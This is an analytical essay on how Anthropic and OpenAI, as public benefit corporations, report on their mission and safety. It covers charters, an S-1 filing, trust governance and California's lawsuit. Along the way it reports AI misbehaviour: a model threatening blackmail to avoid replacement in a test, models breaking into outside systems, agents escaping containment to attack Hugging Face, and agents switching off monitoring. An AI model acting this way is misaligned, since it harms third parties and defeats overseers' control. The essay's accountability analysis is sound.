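Anthropic has changed the public benefit in its charter once. The 2021 version committed the company to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions say "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared the versions up to 2024. His copies came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments and had obtained them from the State of Delaware. The certificate of May 7, 2026 also uses the new wording, according to *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer published by CNA.

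The 2021 wording named three kinds of improvement, which a benefit report could have addressed one at a time. The current wording names none, and the "long term benefit" it refers to can't be shown in a statement that covers two years. A practitioner asked to give assurance on that benefit would have no criteria to apply. The word "responsibly" is more promising, because a company can write down in advance what responsible development requires, and an outsider can compare its conduct with that text. Anthropic has done this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document on how it manages the most serious risks from its models. But it can rewrite that policy without amending the charter, as it did in February 2026.

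Anthropic's charter does not seem to promise anything beyond the minimum in section 366, such as publishing the statement or using an outside standard. Stein-Perlman concluded in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that everything in the charter was standard except the purpose clause and the rules on a special class of stock. He said he lacked the background to notice a well-hidden loophole, but a promise to publish a report would not be hard to spot.

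The bylaws are harder to rule out. A private company does not file them with the state, so Anthropic's could contain such a promise without outsiders knowing. But if Anthropic had promised to publish its statements, they would probably be on its website. Anthropic does not appear to hold B Lab's certification either.

### The stockholder statement

Delaware requires a statement at least every two years, so Anthropic should have given its stockholders at least two by the end of 2025. No copy seems to have become public. The company could have met its duty by emailing a few pages to its investors, so the lack of a public copy is not evidence of a breach, or of how frank the statements were. Willison points out that PBCs, unlike nonprofits, do not have to file public documents with the US tax authority every year.

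Until November 2026, the stockholders entitled to the statement were mostly founders, employees, investment funds and business partners. Many had other sources of information about the company, and all had a financial reason to keep bad news private.

The listing made anyone who bought even one share a stockholder, and Anthropic must give its stockholders a statement by November 2028. A statement sent to so many people will not stay private for long. Anthropic's directors will write their next one knowing that journalists and critics will read it, which may make it more careful but not more candid.

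Stockholders will also find it easier to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, the 2% stake needed to sue would have cost $30 billion. Now that the company is listed, $2 million in stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. Stockholders would still have to overcome the protection that Delaware gives directors. CNA reports that Anthropic reminded investors of this protection in its IPO documents.

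### What the share offering brought out

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026, published the document on October 26 and amended it on November 2, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The filing is more than 300 pages long, and 93 of those pages cover risks.

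On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic states that it is "required to balance" its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its public benefit. It calls its governance structure "novel". Inside the filing, it presents the public benefit largely as a risk to investors. CNA reports that Anthropic warns its board may not settle conflicts in favor of shareholders. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic also warns that pursuing the public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities.

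Anthropic also does not promise to achieve its purpose. The filing uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and includes the sentence "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Lawyers write such sentences to protect companies from lawsuits. Section 366 requires a board to assess the company's success in serving its purpose, and repeating that sentence in a benefit report would not meet that requirement.

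The warnings about AI itself are unusually blunt for a share offering. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation or gain access to other organizations' systems. The company also expects to use its own models to build their successors. Flaws could then pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

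Readers disagree about how candid this is. The Los Angeles Times columnist found the warnings remarkable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies in detail, found them muted. He observes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic wrote far more about catastrophe than an ordinary company would but less than someone familiar with its earlier writing would expect.

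A risk factor describes what could happen, so it is usually not an adverse finding. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. Doing so protects them, because an investor who was warned about a problem will struggle to sue over it. The exception is a risk that has already happened. In 2019 the SEC charged Facebook with presenting the misuse of its users' data as hypothetical when the company knew it had already occurred, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has a strong legal reason to mention real events. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic did cite its recent cybersecurity incidents, which it had already disclosed, as an example of AI behaving in unintended ways.

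No regulator vouches for these statements, and the cover carries the usual notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Outside auditors examine the accounts, but their opinion does not cover the pages on AI risk. But SEC staff do read a filing before the shares go on sale, and may ask the company to substantiate a claim or expand a warning. Investors can also sue the company over a material misstatement in the filing without proving that it meant to deceive them. A false sentence in the registration statement is therefore far riskier for Anthropic than the same sentence in a benefit report.

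The prescribed form of an SEC filing also makes omissions visible. National Law Review reported that the table of Anthropic's contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential draft and stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing. The November 2 version gave a total of $895.4 billion. It is not known whether SEC staff pressed for the figure, but anyone could see that it was missing. A Delaware benefit report has no required tables, so a reader cannot tell what the board has left out.

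The law also determines whom the filing serves. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else and that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for the public. The filing does cover much of what harms the public, but only because lawsuits, new rules and lost customers could reduce the value of the shares. A harm with no financial effect on the company would not belong there. A benefit report is supposed to cover the people affected by the company's conduct, although in Delaware they have no right to read it.

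### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can see and do

Anthropic argued in 2023 that PBC status was not enough, because it permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to do so. The company's response was to create the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust was meant to commit the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit.

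The Trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who elect their successors. The Trust's share of the board was to grow to a majority within four years. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit notes, but it can replace directors who refuse to.

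The listing complicated this arrangement. Anthropic's seven founders now hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarizes an Associated Press report, describes a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break ties, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders are expected to control that committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If this account is right, the Trust can choose a majority of the board only if the founders accept its nominee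 for the seventh seat.

Stockholders can also override the trustees. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting. After reading the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

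The trustees receive some information that the public does not. The company must notify the Trust before certain actions that could significantly change the business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees can presumably also learn a lot from the directors they elect.

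The Trust is also a stockholder, so on a plain reading of section 366 Anthropic owes it the benefit statement. The statement therefore has at least one reader with real power over the board and no money at stake, which is rare among PBCs. The trustees could use it to question directors about a missed objective, or to replace them. They probably could not sue over the directors' balancing, because the Trust's single share has no economic value and falls far short of both the 2% and the $2 million thresholds for a suit.

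The Trust does not report to the public. Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust includes no duty to do so, and loops found that it is not required to make public filings. As of early October 2026, its governing agreement was not public either, though loops thought the share offering might lead to its release. Outsiders therefore have no way of knowing whether the trustees have read the benefit statements or objected to any of them.

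The public also learns little about why directors leave. Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's board seats, resigned in May 2026. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest, and as of October the trustees had not filled his seat. Delaware has no equivalent of Rhode Island's rule on departing directors' letters, so the public depends on what a former director chooses to say.

### What Anthropic publishes about safety

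Anthropic's public reporting takes three main forms. Its Transparency Hub is a set of web pages with summaries of its models and regularly updated figures, such as the number of accounts banned and government requests received. A system card is a long technical document that accompanies a major new model and describes the company's tests and their results. A Risk Report covers the dangers posed by the company's models as a whole and the protections against them.

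System cards contain some of the clearest adverse findings that any AI company has published about itself. In the card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read in emails that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of trials, even when it read that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic also published the advice of Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of the model and recommended against releasing that version because it tended to deceive. Anthropic said it had since fixed the main problem.

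Outsiders would not have known about the blackmail test if Anthropic had not published it, and the resulting headlines were unflattering. But the finding came from a laboratory exercise, and the company presented it as evidence that its testing worked. Publishing it damaged the company less than admitting that a customer had been harmed would have.

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and said it would publish one every three to six months. Under certain conditions that depend on how capable its models are, it must also appoint outside experts to review the report. The reviewers must be free of major conflicts of interest, see the report with few or no redactions, and publish their assessment. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review but that it was already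 running trials.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has done such reviews. In 2025 it examined a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and in 2026 a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disputed parts of the reasoning, including how much Anthropic could infer from good behavior in tests if the model might recognize that it was being tested.

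These reviews come closer to independent assurance than anything Delaware requires. An outsider examined a specific claim and published a reasoned view, including its disagreements. METR's argument about testing is also more informative than an accountant's standard wording, because it shows readers which part of the case is weak. But Anthropic's policy does not hold reviewers to an accountant's code of independence, and neither Anthropic nor its reviewers work from fixed criteria that a second reviewer could use to check the first. Anthropic decides what the report covers, as a company does in an ordinary assurance engagement.

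### The dropped pledge and the July 2026 disclosure

Version 3 also removed Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It took a similar position with investors eight months later. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that the company will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside it) but will not slow down on its own.

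Anthropic disclosed this change by publishing the new policy, although no regulator or leak forced it to. But it could hardly have withdrawn a public pledge in private, and journalists could find the change by comparing the two versions. A published policy can be useful even when the company is free to weaken it, because a company that sets its objectives in a statement for stockholders can drop one without the public noticing. Critics noticed this change. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that before the listing, safety advocates signed an open letter accusing Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

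The disclosure of July 30, 2026 was worse for the company because it concerned real victims. Anthropic said that three of its models, one of them used only internally, had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April. The finding was adverse, the public did not know about it, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to leave it out.

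Anthropic made the announcement itself, though events elsewhere may have prompted it. Two weeks earlier Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had disclosed an attack on its systems, and OpenAI then traced the attack to its own AI agents. Any developer running similar tests had reason to check its records and to expect questions if it kept quiet. The affected organizations might also have gone public. Anthropic might have made the announcement anyway, but the timing makes it weaker evidence of a habit of candor than the 2025 system card, which no outside event obviously prompted.

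In the months between the first incident and the announcement, Anthropic continued to publish other safety documents, including a June system card for Mythos 5, one of the models involved. If staff already knew about the break-ins in the spring, those documents gave readers an incomplete picture, but the company had nothing to leave out if it found the break-ins only in July.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The pause came six months after the company gave up its pledge to pause work. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, Reuters reported.

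### Whether safety reports can replace a benefit report

Anthropic has a strong case on several points. Its safety documents are public and appear with each major model, several times a year, while a benefit statement goes to stockholders and is required only every two years. The safety documents contain test results that outsiders can examine and sometimes reproduce, and METR has published disagreements with them. A stockholder statement could satisfy section 366 without any of this. Anthropic could also fairly say that the public needs information about safety more than about any other part of its purpose, and that a general report on its public benefits would be less useful than a system card.

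But Anthropic chooses what its reports cover. Its charter purpose is to benefit humanity, and Delaware law also requires it to consider the interests of everyone its conduct materially affects. The Risk Reports concentrate on extreme dangers and are not designed to show whether AI has reduced a translator's income or whether Anthropic trained its models on an author's books. The company acknowledges in its registration statement that AI may severely disrupt the economy and that the company faces copyright disputes. It also does economic research, including an index of how people use Claude, and has committed $200 million to work with governments on economic change, the Hindustan Times reports. This research can be valuable, but Anthropic decides what to measure, and a study of the whole economy does not assess the company's own conduct.

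Experts interviewed by the Associated Press similarly said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its overall benefit to society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She also described a Silicon Valley bubble whose members sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. Directors who share that belief could honestly write a glowing benefit report.

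Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders intend to give away 80% of their wealth. If the board chose to measure public benefit by charitable giving, it could report complete success even in a year when the company's models broke into other people's systems.

Section 366 would allow that measure. But the board must also assess how well the company has served the people its conduct affects, and an honest assessment for 2026 would have to mention the three organizations.

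## OpenAI: an annual public report owed to two attorneys general

OpenAI is the only AI developer organized as a PBC that is known to owe the public an annual report. The duty comes from conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set in October 2025, before OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a PBC. As of December 4, 2026, there was no sign of a first report.

### One sentence in each agreement

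OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and from 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the whole business, leaving the nonprofit to fund work in fields such as health care and education. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the two attorneys general not to object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to protect charitable assets, prioritize safety and keep the company in the state. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the PBC's directors.

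The conditions are in two documents, known together as the restructuring agreements: a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, and a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum deals with reporting in a single sentence, which commits OpenAI's new company to "provide fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Paragraph 15 of the Delaware statement contains the same commitment, according to a clause-by-clause review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring.

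The sentence doubles the frequency that section 366 requires and makes the report public. The word "fully" also seems to allow fewer redactions than the model law does. Unlike Delaware law, the sentence does not require the board to state its objectives or give facts about whether it met them, and it does not mention the people affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI still owes its stockholders a Delaware statement with those contents by October 2027, and could meet both duties with one document.

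The memorandum sets no standard for measuring progress. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The mission statement doesn't mention safety. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to it in OpenAI's nine annual tax filings as a nonprofit, the last of which removed every reference to safety. OpenAI could therefore report progress toward its mission and say little about safety. However, paragraph 8 of the memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

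The closest thing to a standard for judging the report is the OpenAI Charter, which the company must publish and use in carrying out its mission. Its headings are broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Under "technical leadership", OpenAI could count a model that beats its rivals as progress. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, have also written that the safer future is one in which many people hold the power that AI brings. They compared AI safeguards to better roads and seat-belt laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On that view, every wide release serves the mission, but a critic might list the same release among the year's dangers. Before giving assurance on the report, a practitioner would have to get OpenAI to choose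 between these readings.

The verb "demonstrate" is also a problem because it assumes that there is progress to show. Nevada's law required xAI's directors to say whether the company had failed in its purpose, but OpenAI's directors do not have to answer that question. A staff member told to write a report that "demonstrates progress" will naturally look for achievements.

The memorandum also does not provide for any check of the report, and it does not mention an auditor, a third-party standard or assurance at either level. Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control. If Bonta's office wanted a specialist to examine the annual report, it would apparently have to pay for one itself.

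There is no penalty for a late, thin or missing report. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to publish. The judge could easily tell whether a report existed, but would have little basis for calling a poor one inadequate. The agreement is between the attorney general and the Foundation, so ChatGPT users who want the report published would probably have to persuade Bonta to act. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still counts the agreement as a gain, because attorneys general normally regulate nonprofits and not PBCs, and here they can enforce specific promises, including the one on public reporting.

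The attorneys general also have access that the public lacks. Senior executives of the PBC must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. Before those meetings, OpenAI must supply timely information on its operations and its progress toward the mission. None of this is public, including whether the meetings have taken place. Bonta's staff may have received a fuller account than any published report would contain, although his later complaint that OpenAI withheld information makes that unlikely.

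### Whether the first report is late

Whether OpenAI has missed a deadline depends on what "at least annually" means for a company that has never reported before. On the simplest reading, the first report was due within a year of the agreement, by October 27, 2026, or a day later if the year began when the restructuring closed. On a more generous reading, OpenAI owes one report per calendar year and has until December 31. The most generous reading extends the one-year deadline by the 120 days the model law allows for writing the report, which would make it due in late February 2027.

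The simplest reading, that the first report is due about a year after the restructuring closed, seems the best one. The clause was meant to let the public follow what OpenAI did after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain wrote in September that the report was due "soon" because the deal had closed in late October. But OpenAI could fairly point out that the memorandum sets no deadline for the report, though it does set them elsewhere. It gives OpenAI "within one year" to name a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and 21 days for notice of certain transactions.

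OpenAI kept the promise that had a deadline. On September 9, about seven weeks early, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published for the agreement's first anniversary, describes this as the bare minimum at the last minute and suggests that bad publicity prompted it. Even so, the deadline let anyone check that OpenAI had made the appointment on time.

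OpenAI may have published a report under a title that nobody has connected with paragraph 17. It could also argue that its other publications together already meet the requirement, since the memorandum prescribes no format. That argument would be weak for the grants it announces through the Foundation, because paragraph 17 puts the duty on the PBC. It would be stronger for the company's safety documents, but each of these covers one model or one incident, so readers have to draw overall conclusions themselves.

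When the agreements were signed, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Neither appears to have commented publicly on the report since the anniversary, and OpenAI does not appear to have said when the report will come.

### What critics wanted the report to cover

Not For Private Gain's September paper came from staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that uncovered xAI's change of status, and of Encode AI, which campaigns on AI policy. They rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. They found five clearly met. They could only presume that OpenAI was meeting another eight, because the evidence was private. They thought it might be breaking three, called one partly met and one uncertain, and left two open, including the annual report.

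They then listed eight topics for the first report. Most of the information is in documents OpenAI already has, so covering these topics would take little work.

| Topic requested | What was already public in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | No definition; the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is private |
| When the safety committee has used its powers | Two formal requests to delay models, without dates or names |
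| Staff and money for the committee | No sign of dedicated staff, and no figures |
| How the committee learned of safety incidents | Only that it would oversee the inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face |
| How directors handle duties to both boards | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board |
| How OpenAI would stop competing and help a safer rival that was close to AGI, as its Charter promises | The promise is still in the Charter, without a plan |
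| Whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing | Press reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner |
| How the PBC decides that a director is independent | No published test, and no list of who sits on the board's committees |

Two of these requests, on when the safety committee stepped in and what it was told about incidents, could bring out bad news. The coalition also asked that the report give actual amounts instead of "generically describing the categories of support", so that readers could compare one year with the next. Murray proposed much the same for benefit corporations in 2015.

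The overlap between the two boards also affects the Delaware statement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the stockholder statement from outside the board that wrote it. The OpenAI Foundation is also a stockholder, but nine of its directors would be reading a statement they had approved as members of the company's board.

The coalition's list covers how the Foundation supervises the company but hardly touches on how the company has treated the people who use its products. Paragraph 12 of the memorandum commits OpenAI to reducing risks to teenagers, and eight states sued the company over this subject on October 14, 2026. They allege that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children and other vulnerable users to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and that it has added age-specific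 protections and will keep improving them. No court has decided whether the states are right. A report could cover all eight topics on the list without mentioning these lawsuits, but it would then miss a large part of what "benefits all of humanity" ought to mean.

The coalition expects the Foundation's giving to feature prominently in the report. OpenAI has said that the Foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion over a year in areas including disease research and the economic effects of AI, as part of a much larger commitment. That is about half a percent of the Foundation's stake in the company, which the coalition valued at close to $200 billion. Private foundations are legally required to spend 5% a year, but the requirement does not apply to the Foundation. Grants are easy to count and pleasant to read about, but reporting them would not show readers how the PBC builds its models.

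### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

The best public evidence about OpenAI's safety committee came from Elon Musk's suit against the company, which went to trial in spring 2026. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors who can halt a model's release. He testified on May 12 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

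This shows that the committee's power exists in practice, but it is less flattering to OpenAI, which at least twice was preparing to release a model that its own overseers did not consider ready or had not been able to judge in time. The company had a commercial reason to keep that quiet, and the public found out only because a competitor had sued and lawyers could question Kolter under oath.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, what the committee was worried about, or whether the company changed anything before releasing them. OpenAI could answer those questions in one paragraph of an annual report. It might object that describing a weakness would help people exploit it. That is reasonable while the weakness lasts, but much less so a year after the company has fixed it.

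The coalition found the testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, more troubling. Asked whether the Foundation employs safety researchers, he described it as "a grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreements do not require the Foundation to employ safety researchers, but they do make its committee responsible for overseeing safety at the PBC. Taylor left out that duty, which the attorneys general had fought hardest to keep.

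The case also exposed directors' outside business interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The memorandum lets the PBC's own board decide whether a director is independent. The holdings show why the coalition wanted to know how the board decides this, though they do not prove that any contract was bad for OpenAI. Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, used evidence from the same trial in a letter to Bonta. In a release from the Economic Security Project, it argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they stood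 to gain.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed research environment and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face's computer systems. It was OpenAI's most serious known safety failure, and it happened in the first year that a mission report would cover.

The order of events matters for judging OpenAI's candor. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible. It had taken about a week to realize this, according to Not For Private Gain, and did so only after Hugging Face's announcement. The public already knew about the attack, but might not have learned who was behind it without OpenAI's disclosure.

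In the following weeks OpenAI released facts that no outsider could have known. Its staff had noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages as early as May, but did not understand what it meant. In late June its responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning on those tests, though it had publicly stressed the system's importance. It published a long technical report on August 26, the same day as an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

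These findings are clearly adverse, and OpenAI published them far sooner than it would have in an annual report. It has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls. It has also promised stricter isolation and more spending on monitoring. The company deserves credit for this, though it was explaining an event that was already in the news and known to law enforcement.

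Nobody has said whether the safety committee knew about the warning signs in May and June, which matters for whether OpenAI complied with the restructuring agreements. The coalition rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, because the attack looks foreseeable in hindsight. That rating goes further than the evidence allows, because the rule limits which interests directors may consider, and engineers do not break it by misjudging a risk. If directors knew of the warnings and let testing continue to keep a product on schedule, they probably did break it. The board's records would settle the matter, but they are not public.

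### What OpenAI publishes by choice

OpenAI publishes a good deal that partly resembles a mission report. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, announced that OpenAI's new model Astra was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human help. The announcement is some evidence of candor, since a company that wanted to look harmless would not have made it, but it is weaker evidence than the admissions about May and June because it also advertises how powerful the model is.

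The framework was out of date by then. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year and to revise it before any model became Critical. Not For Private Gain found no update since April 2025, so the company was devising safeguards for Astra as it went along. OpenAI had announced on August 18 that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) reported a related complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of its models. If the group is right, these assessments are missing as well as the promised mission report.

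OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published later in the autumn, is an update on how far AI agents now do the company's own research. It has qualities that a good benefit report needs, such as defined measures and figures covering several months. Agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though OpenAI states that the picture is only partial. It also reports that researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment (making models do what people intend) rose by 77% between January and September, and rose faster after the Hugging Face attack. The increase is encouraging, but without the starting figure readers can't tell whether safety takes up a twentieth of OpenAI's research time or a third.

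OpenAI says it shares this work because AI companies should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It is therefore asking for a new reporting duty on the whole industry while its existing one appears unfulfilled. The two duties are not quite comparable, because OpenAI can define "agents' success rate" precisely, while nobody has defined "progress toward the mission".

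In an essay published for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary on November 30, OpenAI also wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It added that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and it proposed shared limits on how far AI may advance before safeguards are in place.

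In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law professor Lévesque (2026) argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have very different legal structures but all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence against this view, since stopping work on its best models for a time does not fit it well. But OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company and while regulators were asking questions, so caution and self-interest may both have favored a pause. A mission report could help readers decide between these explanations if it recorded who ordered the pause and whether the safety committee had asked for it.

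### Two counts of the same problem

*OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that in September OpenAI reported several more safety incidents on its own initiative and set up a process for disclosing others. Early in October OpenAI added that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Neither disclosure gave the public a total, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of November 16 did. It alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

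This is the closest thing to the test in which another record shows what a company knew and did not publish. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. Some may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have. OpenAI was still reviewing its records in October, so it may not have known of all 80 when it published its September list. But by mid-November a regulator had a number that the public had not seen, and OpenAI was not the one to publish it.

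Bonta's office says that it got little more than the number. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement to CBS News, quoted in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over something every major AI lab has identified. Both sides may be describing the same documents, since a company can publish hundreds of pages on one incident and still refuse to hand over its list of the others.

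*OpenAI Report Card* is an assessment by outsiders without that kind of access. It grades the company on its duties under the law and the memorandum, and its first two verdicts are that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and that it has removed safety from its mission and dismantled its safety teams. It cites court papers, letters and news stories, including reports that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years. It is a useful index, but everything in it was already public, and it sometimes overstates the agreement. The memorandum requires the PBC to give the Foundation the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably asks for, and the Foundation may never have asked. It does not require the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, though the report card claims it does.

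### California goes to court

Bonta's lawsuit names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He filed it in the San Francisco Superior Court, where disputes under the memorandum also go, but neither of his two claims is for breach of the memorandum. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state complains at length about withheld information in the opening paragraphs but does not mention the annual report there.

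Bonta had good reasons to choose those laws. Under the memorandum he could hope for an order to publish. Under the unfair competition law he can seek court-ordered changes to how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The profits and the court-ordered changes matter far more than the penalties. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI, though the state may argue for a much higher count. Thirteen months earlier, Bonta had announced that the restructuring would ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety. He now blames the attack on a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has ruled on these allegations.

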